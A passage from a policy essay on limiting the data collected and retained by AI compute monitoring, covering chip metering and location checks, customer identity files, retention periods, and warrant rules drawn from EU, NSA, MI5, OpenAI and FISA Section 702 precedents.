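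The same experiments show why a minimisation rule should protect more than "content". Power readings contain none of a customer's code, yet they can show when a company is training a new model. A rule that let officials collect any "technical data" would cover these readings too. If the purpose is to find large runs, the provider could keep the readings and report only the result.

The distinction between training and everyday use may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of what chips could enforce, warns that the two may come to look alike as models do more computing while they answer. If so, officials will be tempted to ask for more detailed records.

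### The customer's file

Egan and Heim drew on banking rules to list what a provider might collect to identify a customer that crosses the threshold. For the company, this includes proof of incorporation, a tax number, and lists of its directors and board members. For key staff and owners, it includes date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. Egan and Heim offered the list as a starting point for consultation.

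They also listed signs of high risk that a provider might have to report:

- The customer is on a US sanctions or export blacklist.
- Its owners or board have strong ties to a country of concern, or its managers are affiliated with research institutions there.
- Its logins come from such a country, or large amounts of data go there.
- The source of its money is unclear.
- It asks for far more compute than today's leading models usually need.

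Egan and Heim were careful to keep providers out of customers' code, but this part of their scheme is much less restrained about collecting data. An owner's nationality may matter for export control. A home address seems to add less once the provider has confirmed the person's identity, and a manager's post at a Chinese university is often just an academic job. A smaller file would hold the company's name, its ultimate owners, and the result and date of each check. The provider could ask for more if a check failed.

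Providers may also need to compare customer lists, since a company could spread its work among several providers. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. This would disclose much less data than sending every list to a government office.

### Metering on the chip and proofs of compliance

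Bills are good evidence when the provider and the customer are separate companies. But Google and Meta run much of their AI on their own hardware, so no independent company bills them for that computing. On-chip metering is meant to help in such cases. Chips already contain counters that count the instructions they carry out. A metered chip would add up its operations, sign the total with a secret key stored inside it, and send out the signed total at intervals. The regulator could then add up each company's totals without learning anything else about the work.

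A company that runs its own hardware could tamper with the chip being measured. Rahman and Tajdari note that their method works in this case only if the chip stops the company from switching off the readings or sending false ones. FlexHEG, a proposal for tamper-resistant equipment of this kind, would also let a company prove that it had not done something. If its declared jobs account for all the operations on its chips, no computing time remains for a secret run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes FlexHEG as still at an early design stage.

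Other researchers propose monitoring network cables instead of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) focuses on the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. Related proposals would record a cryptographic "commitment" to the traffic, a short code that fixes what the data was without revealing it. In a dispute, the company could produce the data and an inspector could check it against the code. A regulator would not have to trust thousands of separate chips, but it would need to be sure it had found every cable.

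A cryptographic proof of compliance could establish more detailed facts, such as whether a developer ran a required safety test. The most practical version uses confidential computing, the protected hardware that already keeps cloud providers from reading customers' data. As Heim and colleagues describe it, the customer would run the job inside the protected part of the chip. The chip would then sign a statement about a particular property of the job, and the provider or regulator would check the signature. The regulator would learn that the test took place without seeing the model or its data.

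Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. One scheme for proving which data a developer had trained on still required the developer to show sensitive data to the checker. Zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware, can in principle prove a statement without revealing anything else. But producing one usually takes many times more computing than the original calculation, which is a serious drawback when that calculation took four months.

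For now, a law could rely on bills for rented chips and, once the hardware is trustworthy, on simple metering for company-owned chips. Requiring developers to prove everything they did would be premature.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are much closer to everyday use. The landmark server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, so the server knows which chip replied. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go out and back.

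A chip-security specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* puts internet signals at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would shrink the radius to 1,000 kilometres. A regulator should be wary of using this smaller radius as proof, because a smuggler with a private fibre line can beat ordinary internet delays. The larger radius is more reliable because it assumes signals travel at the speed of light, which no smuggler can exceed.

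Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that attackers can only add delay, which makes the area of possible locations suspiciously large. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that attackers can also reduce delay with fast private lines. These claims are compatible because Dorsey's holds for the speed-of-light limit, while Avellar and Grunewald's applies to any finer estimate that assumes normal internet speeds.

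A rough limit on where a chip could be is often good enough. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in mainland China, because even the southern Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away. IAPS distinguishes checking that a chip is outside the restricted countries from the much harder task of finding a chip that could be anywhere. It considers the simpler check cheap and probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It also notes that equipment costing about $200 can fool GPS. Export control hardly needs the extra precision GPS offers.

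Tests so far are encouraging. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used timing measurements from public servers to check a rented machine's true location against 11 false ones around the world. The method accepted the true location and rejected nine of the false ones. It could not reject the other two; a timing check works well only with servers in the right places.

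Another weakness is that somebody with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, copy it to a computer in Singapore and run the chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by tiny physical differences in its hardware instead, and they re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the location check also works only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it would miss a diversion during shipping.

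More intrusive checks are not necessarily more reliable. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment accusing three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as highly effective and "not invasive", and on-site inspections as equally effective but invasive. They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within a day or two. That would be hard to fake, but it would require a central register of who owns which chip.

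A timing check alone needs far less data. The regulator could hold a chip's number, the country where it is allowed to be, and the result of the latest check. The exporter would keep the customer's name and hand it over only if a check failed. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act would allow a register that holds much more than this.

Nvidia's own tool probably also collects more data than is needed to locate a chip. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the company built its location software to let customers track their chips' overall computing performance as well. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool that Nvidia now requires from specialised cloud companies outside the United States combines signal delays with other server data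 and already covers more than 100,000 chips. Performance data may help customers run their data centres, but a regulator doesn't need it to know what country a chip is in.

### The dispute over chip security

Critics of these checks worry more about what a hacker could do than about what a regulator would learn. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that any new tracking function gives attackers another way to break in. American companies and government agencies use the same chips, so a flaw could reveal where sensitive computers are. If the function could also disable a chip, an attacker might shut down a hospital or a power grid. Such a flaw could remain in older chips for years.

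The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a timing check needs only a software update and relies on a feature that already lets customers verify a chip's identity. The software could report the chip's location to within about 50 miles, but could not read the chip's computations or switch it off.

That is a good answer for a narrowly designed check. A chip that can only sign a random number gives an attacker little to exploit, though any networked software can contain mistakes. The answer is weaker if the chip's function is later expanded. The Senate's original bill directed officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, and some supporters of location checks also favour remote locking. Congress could address much of the objection by forbidding any remote command that changes how a chip works.

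Both sides also argue about the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used it. Clipper is a poor comparison for timing checks because it gave officials access to private conversations, while a timing check gives them a distance. It is a better comparison for proposals that would let officials inspect the work a chip does.

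CSIS has more practical doubts. Some data centres have no outside connection, for security reasons, and big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that sends no signal has not necessarily been smuggled. A Chinese military contractor could also use a chip in Singapore over the internet. CSIS wanted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to review the technology before Congress required it.

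The Fund answers the first point by noting that the bill would allow on-site audits for disconnected sites. Location checks cannot solve the contractor problem, but that is a reason to check large rental customers separately rather than to add customers' names to every location record.

The dispute over feasibility is mostly settled. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America. A tool that covers 100,000 chips makes "infeasible" hard to defend, though that coverage doesn't show how well the tool would resist a determined government.

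Foreign buyers' trust may be the more lasting problem. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator's statement referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor. Such suspicions are much easier to answer if outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that it sends only a signature than if the software is secret or constantly changing.

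### Proof of eligibility for AI models

AI companies that check their users mostly rely on identity documents. A passport shows a name, a face, a date and place of birth, a nationality and a document number. If users must be adults, the company needs to know only that a user is over the age limit, not their date of birth.

A digital credential can prove a single fact about a user without revealing others. An organisation that already knows the person, such as a passport office or a bank, signs statements about them and puts these on their phone. When an AI company asks whether the user is over 18, the phone sends only "yes" and proof that the issuer signed that statement. A 2024 EU law requires member countries to offer people a digital wallet that can reveal selected facts.

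| Method | What the AI company or its contractor keeps | What a thief or an agency could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Store the document | A passport image, and sometimes a selfie | Name, face, birth date, nationality and document number |
| Check the document, then delete it | The result and the date | That the user passed, unless somebody kept a copy |
| Ask for proof of one fact | The result, the date and perhaps the proof itself | That the user passed |

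The fact a company checks should match the rule it is applying. US export rules generally let permanent residents receive controlled technology on the same terms as citizens. A company that recorded nationality to apply those rules would learn more than it needed, and might still wrongly turn away a French citizen with a green card. Recording only "eligible under the export rules" would be more private and more accurate, if an issuer were willing to vouch for it. A stricter order, such as the June 2026 ban on all foreign nationals, would need a different statement.

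This method has limits. A user can lend their phone to someone else, and people without a digital credential need another way to prove their age. If the phone contacts the issuer at each check, the issuer may learn which AI services a person uses, so a good design lets the company verify the signature without contacting anyone. The proof also doesn't make paying customers anonymous, because the company still has their card details.

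Companies also want to keep out people they have banned, but a bare "yes" would let a banned user return with a new account. The credential can deal with this by giving each company a different code for the same person. Each company would recognise a returning user, but two companies could not match their records by comparing codes.

For the most dangerous capabilities, such as detailed help with work on viruses, a company may reasonably want a way to identify the user, but it does not need to hold the user's passport. The issuer could keep the user's identity on record and release it only after evidence of misuse, though the law would have to specify who decides what counts as evidence.

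## How long should the records be kept?

Keeping even a small record becomes riskier over time, because officials, litigants and lawmakers can later find new uses for it. A retention limit is meant to end that risk on a known date, but the date is harder to enforce than to choose. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, kept data for years past the legal deadline for deleting it, and an American court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. A limit on compute records would work best if deletion were automatic and the law specified in advance who could postpone it.

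### Periods, storage and exceptions

A retention period can be a minimum, a maximum or both. Investigators want a minimum so that the records still exist when they need them, but only a maximum protects the people the records describe.

A maximum can be a fixed period, such as 12 months, or depend on an event, such as the end of an inquiry. A fixed period is easy to automate and inspect, but it is a guess about how long the record will be useful. Deletion after an event fits the purpose better. Under such a rule, the language lab's file might last only a few weeks. But an official has to decide that the event has happened, and a busy office may leave files open indefinitely. The EU's AI Act has this problem because its deletion rule sets no final date. A law could combine the two by requiring deletion when the inquiry closes, and after 12 months at the latest unless a named official renews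 the file in writing.

The law also has to specify who stores the records. If the regulator holds them all, an official can search every customer at once, and other agencies know where to ask. If each compute provider keeps its own, officials have to request particular records, and the provider can log the requests. But hackers can break into a provider too, and a deletion rule that binds only the regulator would not cover the provider's copies.

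Investigations need an exception to the usual expiry of records, but it can be narrow. Under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law, US officials can tell a provider to preserve a customer's existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the request for another 90 days. Other customers' records still expire as usual. Lawsuits are harder to plan for, because each side must keep evidence that may be relevant, and a judge can order either side to keep more.

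### Two years or seven?

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposes keeping records from cloud identity checks for at least two years. The department reasoned that hackers often rent a server, attack from it and quickly move to another, so police may need time to identify the customer. It called two years a preliminary choice and asked for alternatives. Its explanation has no figures on how old such records usually are when police ask for them.

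The two years would start when the account was last used or closed, so if a foreign start-up opened an account in 2025 and logged in every month until 2035, the provider would keep its original identity file until 2037. The provider would keep loyal customers' files the longest, but would keep those of a hacker who used an account for a week for only about two years, even though the hacker poses the greater risk. Counting from the date of each record would fix this for login logs, though the provider would still need some proof of a current customer's identity.

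The department also asked whether providers should have to securely delete data on accounts that only Americans own and use. This was the closest the proposal came to a maximum retention period. Such a rule would have helped the language lab, since a provider that had confirmed the lab was American would have had no further reason to keep the extra data.

California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required operators to keep "appropriate records of actions taken" under its customer checks for seven years. The bill gave no reason for this period. The state's Attorney General could request the records, so the period was probably meant to let operators prove that they had done the checks. A dated note of each result would be enough to prove this without storing the customer's card number.

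| | BIS proposal, 2024 | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum period | Two years | Seven years |
| What it covers | Identity evidence and how the provider checked it | Records of the operator's checks and policies |
| When it starts | Last use or closure of the account | Not stated |
| Reason given | Police access after suspected hacking | None |
| Duty to delete afterwards | None | None |

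SB 1047 also required operators to keep customers' IP addresses and login times but set no time limit. A cautious operator might have kept them for seven years or forever. The bill did set a period for AI developers, who had to keep their safety plans and test results for as long as a model was available, plus five years. That period is long but easier to justify, because it is tied to the life of the product and the records describe tests more than people.

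Prosecutors can argue that evidence should be kept for as long as they can bring a case. In April 2024 Congress doubled that time to ten years for violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the BIS proposal. The Treasury then doubled its record-keeping period for sanctions to match. Commerce could make the same argument about cloud customers. But having ten years to prosecute suspects does not mean officials need ten years of records on everyone else, and a preservation request would cover the suspects.

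Compute monitoring could mostly serve its purposes with shorter retention periods. A very large training run takes a few months, so a running total of each customer's chip-hours over the past year would normally reveal it. Few developers would spread a run over much longer, since the model would be out of date when they finished. To check that a chip is still outside China, a regulator needs the latest location result and perhaps the one before. Smuggling cases can take years to build, but they depend on sales and ownership records, which exporters already have to keep for five years.

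### Blanket retention in the EU

The EU's 2006 Data Retention Directive is the largest test of compulsory storage by companies. Phone and internet companies had to record who contacted whom, when and from where, though not what they said. Each member country chose a storage period between 6 and 24 months.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It objected that companies had to store data on practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime, and that the directive did not properly limit who could see it. The judges also criticised the retention period, because the directive applied the same range to every type of data, however useful, and gave no objective criteria for choosing a period within it. The directive also did not ensure that companies irreversibly destroyed the data when the period ended. The BIS proposal has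 similar faults, since it sets one period for a whole identity file and imposes no duty to destroy it.

National retention laws outlasted the directive, so the court had to rule on them separately. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that countries could not require general retention of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, but could target particular people or places in serious cases. Germany's law set much shorter periods, ten weeks for traffic data and four weeks for location data. The court rejected that law too, in *SpaceNet* (2022), because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a person's habits and relationships, so a short period could not make up for collecting data on everyone.

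The court has allowed more exceptions over time. In 2020 it accepted general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security, and general retention of internet addresses to fight serious crime. In 2024 it let France keep internet addresses to pursue online piracy, provided companies stored them strictly apart from other data.

In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, proposed extending that reasoning to all traffic and location data. He would allow general retention if a "genuinely watertight separation" stopped anyone from combining the different types of data for as long as companies held them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Belgium's 2022 law would still fail his test, partly because it lacks that separation and partly because it lets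 companies decide which data to keep and extend the retention period themselves. The judges do not have to follow his opinion.

More than twelve years after the directive was struck down, Spain still requires mass retention of phone metadata under a law closely resembling the Belgian one, according to El Español's *El Tribunal de Justicia europeo pone bajo sospecha la custodia masiva* (2026). EU justice ministers have meanwhile backed work on new retention rules, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported in *В ЕС обеспокоились возможностью тотальной слежки* (2026). It quoted Jean-Paul Garraud, a French member of the European Parliament, who objected that the rules could lead to large-scale surveillance.

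Not all of these rulings would apply to compute. A list of a company's chip-hours reveals little about anyone's private life, so a European court would probably allow it to be kept longer than phone records. Months of chatbot logins are much more like phone records. Szpunar's separation rule would also suit compute providers, which could keep names and chip-hours in different systems and join them only for a customer who crossed a threshold. How well this protected customers would depend on the rules about who may join the files.

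### Phone records left with American companies

The United States moved phone records in the opposite direction, from the state back to companies. After the 2001 terrorist attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk and kept them for five years. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended it and left the records with the phone companies.

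Under the new system, the NSA needed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve each search term, such as a suspect's phone number. The NSA could then collect the records of the suspect's contacts and of those contacts' contacts. Companies stored call records for their own business and because an older telecoms rule required them to keep some for 18 months. The Act did not require them to keep any records for the NSA.

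The NSA still received about 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to the US intelligence director's office. The 2018 total came from only 11 targets, or almost 40 million records per target. These figures include duplicates, and one person can generate thousands of records, but the totals were high mainly because of the second step. If a suspect calls 200 people and each of them calls 200 others, the second step reaches 40,000 phones.

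A compute law could repeat this mistake even if providers kept all the records. Suppose officials could request the files of a suspect customer and everyone "associated with" it. At a university, that might include every lab that paid from the same account, and then every company that had funded one of those labs. Leaving records with providers keeps most of them from the government only if each request is narrow.

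In June 2018 the NSA announced that it had begun deleting all the call records it had received under the Act since 2015. Phone companies had sent it some records that it had no authority to receive, and it could not separate these from the rest. Further problems appeared that autumn, and the NSA stopped using the system in early 2019. The legal authority for the system expired in March 2020.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Two of them gave the FBI new information, and one of those two led to a new investigation. In 2014 the board had found no case in which the older bulk programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The results therefore did not justify keeping everyone's call records for five years, and leaving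 the records with companies seems to have done little harm to security. Compute records may be more useful, since a smuggler has to buy and ship physical chips. Congress could find out by requiring a similar count of results before renewing any register.

### Undeleted data at MI5

MI5 had clear rules on deletion. A law from 2000, and a 2016 Act that later replaced much of it, required the agency to destroy each copy of intercepted material once there was no lawful reason to keep it. A code of practice from January 2016 added maximum retention periods for material intercepted in bulk, normally no more than two years, and called for automatic deletion as far as possible. MI5 also wrote its own retention policies in 2012 and 2013.

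The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023), a ruling in a case brought by two campaign groups, found serious failures by MI5 to follow these rules from late 2014. An internal minute from November 2014 recorded that MI5 was not applying its deletion policy to much of its data and was keeping "a vast amount" that it did not need. Staff did not know everything held in a computer system they used to store and analyse data. Internal papers referred to data in "ungoverned spaces" and compared much of the system to the "wild west".

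MI5 accepted that it should have told its overseer, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, about the compliance problems in 2016. In October 2018 staff told the agency's executive board that the system was not handling data lawfully. That month MI5 told the Home Office that it no longer needed to brief the commissioner, because it had downgraded the compliance risk from red to amber. It briefed the commissioner in February 2019. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal had no evidence that officers deliberately hid anything, but called the delay a serious misjudgement. It also held that Home Secretaries had acted unlawfully over the surveillance warrants, as Brick Court Chambers' *Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepts MI5 and Home Secretaries unlawfully issued bulk surveillance* (2023) explains.

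The campaign groups asked the tribunal to cancel the unlawful warrants and order MI5 to destroy the data it had unlawfully obtained, but the tribunal refused. Finding the affected material would have meant searching years of warrants, and the judges accepted that destroying it would badly damage national security. They added that MI5 had been entitled to collect the data, that it had kept only a small proportion too long, and that there was no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

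The NSA had faced much the same technical problem and deleted everything. It may have done so because its call records had produced so little, whereas MI5 was still using its data. Relying on courts to enforce deletion is therefore risky, because judges become less likely to order the destruction of overdue data as its usefulness increases. A law could avoid this problem by making deletion automatic and barring officials from using any record that has passed its deletion date.

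The commissioner at the time, Sir Adrian Fulford, got faster results by warning MI5 in April 2019 that judges were unlikely to approve future warrants for new data unless it could show it would handle the data lawfully. By October inspectors found its arrangements adequate, although MI5 had barely begun deleting old data from the system.

A chip regulator would be smaller than MI5, but its staff could easily make the same mistake. An analyst might copy part of the register into a spreadsheet to look for patterns, and the copy would remain after the regulator deleted the original entries from the main database. The regulator would need a list of every place staff can store copies, and a system that deletes the copies on the same date as the originals.

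### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court order prevented OpenAI from keeping its deletion promise. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", in an order quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

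OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the court order to keep them affected users of its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as most developers who built products on its models. The order did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored those business customers' prompts and answers. Ordinary users who deleted their chats therefore had less protection than companies with such an agreement.

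The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The order does not explain this exception, but all three have strict data-protection laws. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had listed. In October 2025 the company said that it stored the saved data separately, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that it was not giving it to anyone "at this time".

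The publishers obtained other logs instead. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the following month she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI has said the sample dates from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. Wang pointed out that it was a small fraction of the "tens of billions" of logs the company keeps, and that only the lawyers could see it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. In March 2026 she ordered the company to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Together the two orders cover 108 million logs, close to the 120 million the publishers had requested in mid-2025.

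The preservation order therefore mattered less to most users than OpenAI's normal practice of keeping chats until someone deletes them. The order mainly affected users who had chosen to delete their chats, since it took away that choice. A 30-day deletion policy is only a company's promise, and a court order overrides it, just as the police's statutory powers overrode ministers' promises in Singapore.

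A compute law could state that its deletion dates override any duty to preserve evidence. But a complete ban on preservation would hurt people who sue the government. In 2014 the surveillance court at first refused to let the NSA keep old phone records beyond five years for use in lawsuits. A judge in California then ordered the agency to preserve them, because people challenging the surveillance needed the records to prove that it had affected them, and the surveillance court then allowed it. A better rule would let a judge order that the records of named customers, or a sample if that were enough, be kept for a fixed time in a separate store and used only for the case.

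## When should another agency need a warrant?

Agencies other than the regulator will ask for monitoring records as long as those records exist. The strict purpose clause sketched earlier would block most of these requests. A legislature that wants to allow some of them, say for a murder inquiry, has to decide what the agency must prove and to whom. The main American test case is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which the FBI searches for Americans in messages that the government collected without a warrant. Its history suggests that a warrant rule has to cover searches of data the government already holds, and that agencies will have several ways around a loosely written rule.

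### Four levels of proof

American officials can get a customer's records from a company in four main ways.

| Process | Who decides | What officials must show |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The company | Nothing, though the law limits when a company may agree |
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, a grand jury or often the agency itself | That the records are relevant to a lawful inquiry |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts that make the records likely to matter to a criminal investigation |
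| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place or account |

The Stored Communications Act already sets different legal requirements for different kinds of cloud customer records. A subpoena is enough for the customer's name, address, means of payment, IP address and login times. More detailed usage records need a court order, and prosecutors normally get a warrant for content. Providers may volunteer records to the government only in a few situations, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life.

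So in the language lab example, the immigration agency could probably subpoena the provider for the professor's name and the bill. It could not get the court order, because that requires a criminal investigation and an ordinary visa case is civil.

The Act does not govern transfers between agencies, so a compute law has to set its own levels of proof for the register. The following would be reasonable:

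- **A customer's name:** a court order for each customer. A subpoena is the usual standard, and a name alone reveals little. But an agency that can write its own subpoenas could ask for thousands of names at once, much as ICE asked the IRS for 1.28 million addresses. Police who need one name could still subpoena the provider.
- **Usage history:** a court order for a company's chip-hours, and a warrant for records that follow a person, such as months of chatbot logins.
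- **Content:** a warrant, always. The regulator has no need to hold code, training data or prompts in the first place.

Courts should issue the orders only in serious criminal cases. Otherwise, a visa inquiry would qualify if someone called it criminal. Investigators looking for smuggled chips need easier access because the register exists to help find those chips. They should need only a specific written request that the registrar checks.

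### Collecting data and searching it

A judge can be asked to approve the collection of records or a later search of those records for a particular person. With a compute register, no judge approves the collection, because companies must send in files on all their large customers, whether or not anyone suspects them. A warrant rule would have to apply when an official searches the register for a particular customer, since that is the first point at which officials could have to produce evidence against that customer.

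The government considers a search of its own files minor. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) calls it "a basic analytic step" and points out that it brings in no new data. On this view, officials who obtained data lawfully may also search it.

A good answer comes from *Riley v. California* (2014), where the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully take a phone from someone they arrest still generally need a warrant to search it. Having the phone did not entitle them to everything on it. This argument is persuasive for emails and chats but weaker for invoices, which the Constitution barely protects, so Congress would have to write the rule for those.

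### How a foreigner's messages lead to an American

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 so that intelligence agencies could collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. No judge approves the individual targets. Once a year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the types of intelligence the agencies may seek and their procedures for choosing targets and for storing and searching the results.

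Suppose an analyst targets an engineer in Singapore. The government sends the engineer's email address to the provider, which must hand over messages to and from it. If the engineer has been corresponding with the professor who runs the language lab, their messages go into the database too. The law forbids the government to target Americans, so the government calls this collection "incidental."

ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The government has declined to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, Goitein (2026) scaled up a 2011 figure of 250 million to estimate that the government probably collects close to a billion communications a year. Agencies generally keep the communications for at least five years. Goitein works at the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant rule.

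The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, about 3 percent of all targets in 2025. An agent can search that data for the professor's email address and read the messages that come up. The FBI doesn't need a warrant or an individual order from the surveillance court for this search, although it would have needed one or the other if it had set out to collect the same messages from the professor.

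Compute providers may have to help with this collection too. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public among those the government can direct to help. In 2024, Congress added most other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A warrant rule for a compute register would not protect a foreign customer whose files the government collected this way.

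### Counting the FBI's searches

The FBI's published totals for searches about Americans have fallen enormously, but the method of counting has changed as well.

| Year | Reported searches | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Systems included Section 702 data unless staff opted out |
| 2022 | About 200,000, or 119,383 on the newer count | Staff had to opt in |
| 2023 | 57,094 | The FBI counted each search term once |
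| 2024 | 5,518 | New approval rules from April; total incomplete |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Total incomplete |

The newer method counts a search term once a year, however often agents use it. This change alone reduced the 2022 total by about two-fifths. One person may have ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses, so the total is not a count of people. It also includes some terms that do not concern Americans, because when the FBI runs fifty searches as a batch and one is about an American, it counts all fifty.

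The government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* highlights a 94 percent drop between 2022 and 2025. More than half of that drop came before Congress changed the rules in April 2024, so the new law cannot explain all of it.

That law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, generally required FBI staff to get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American and to write down the facts that justified the search. Searches about politicians or journalists need the deputy director's approval. The Act also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, except to deal with a threat to life or to meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence.

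The ban replaced a 2018 rule that required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in criminal investigations unrelated to national security. According to Goitein, the FBI never complied in the six years the rule was in force. An agency can easily miss or avoid a rule that covers only some purposes, because the agency decides which purpose each search has.

The totals for 2024 and 2025 leave out an unknown number of searches. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* explains that Justice Department lawyers learned in August 2024 of an FBI tool that listed everyone in contact with a target. Agents could pick a name and read that person's messages. The FBI did not regard this as a search, so it did not count it as one and probably skipped the approvals. It switched the tool off in early 2025.

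A second FBI filter tool then came to light. Citing newspaper reports, the Brennan Center says that a secret March 2026 opinion from the surveillance court found that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA were using such tools. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the opinion describes serious abuses affecting Americans' rights. As of late October, the government had not published the opinion. Laperruque (2026) accuses the government of breaking the law by keeping it secret in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

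The approval rules probably reduced searching. FBI staff told the Justice Department's inspector general that "audit fatigue" had made some colleagues reluctant to search the data at all. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the inspector general also found fewer improper searches, though the review covered only one year. Because use of the filter tools wasn't counted, nobody outside the government can say how much searching fell.

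### A tied vote and a lone ruling

In April 2024 the House nearly voted to require a warrant instead of these internal approvals. The amendment, which failed on a 212 to 212 tie, would have required a warrant or a surveillance-court order to read Americans' messages in the database, with some exceptions.

Eight months later a judge reached a similar result on constitutional grounds. Federal agents had arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident, in 2011 as he tried to board a flight on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after he was in prison that some of its evidence came from earlier Section 702 surveillance, and he challenged the case.

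In 2019 the Second Circuit held that the government could collect a defendant's emails with foreign targets without a warrant. But it treated a later search of the stored messages for him as a separate event that had to be reasonable in its own right. The judges worried that such searches let officials look through a vast store of messages for a known person without any reason to suspect that person of a crime. They sent the case back to a trial judge to find out what searches the government had run.

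Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled in December 2024 that such searches generally need a warrant. The government released a declassified version of the ruling in January 2025, according to Just Security's *Court Says Warrant Needed for U.S. Person Queries*. The judge accepted that an exception for foreign intelligence might apply, but only if getting a warrant would have hindered the government. Because the searches had gone on for many months, she found it "simply inconceivable" that applying for one would have hindered it.

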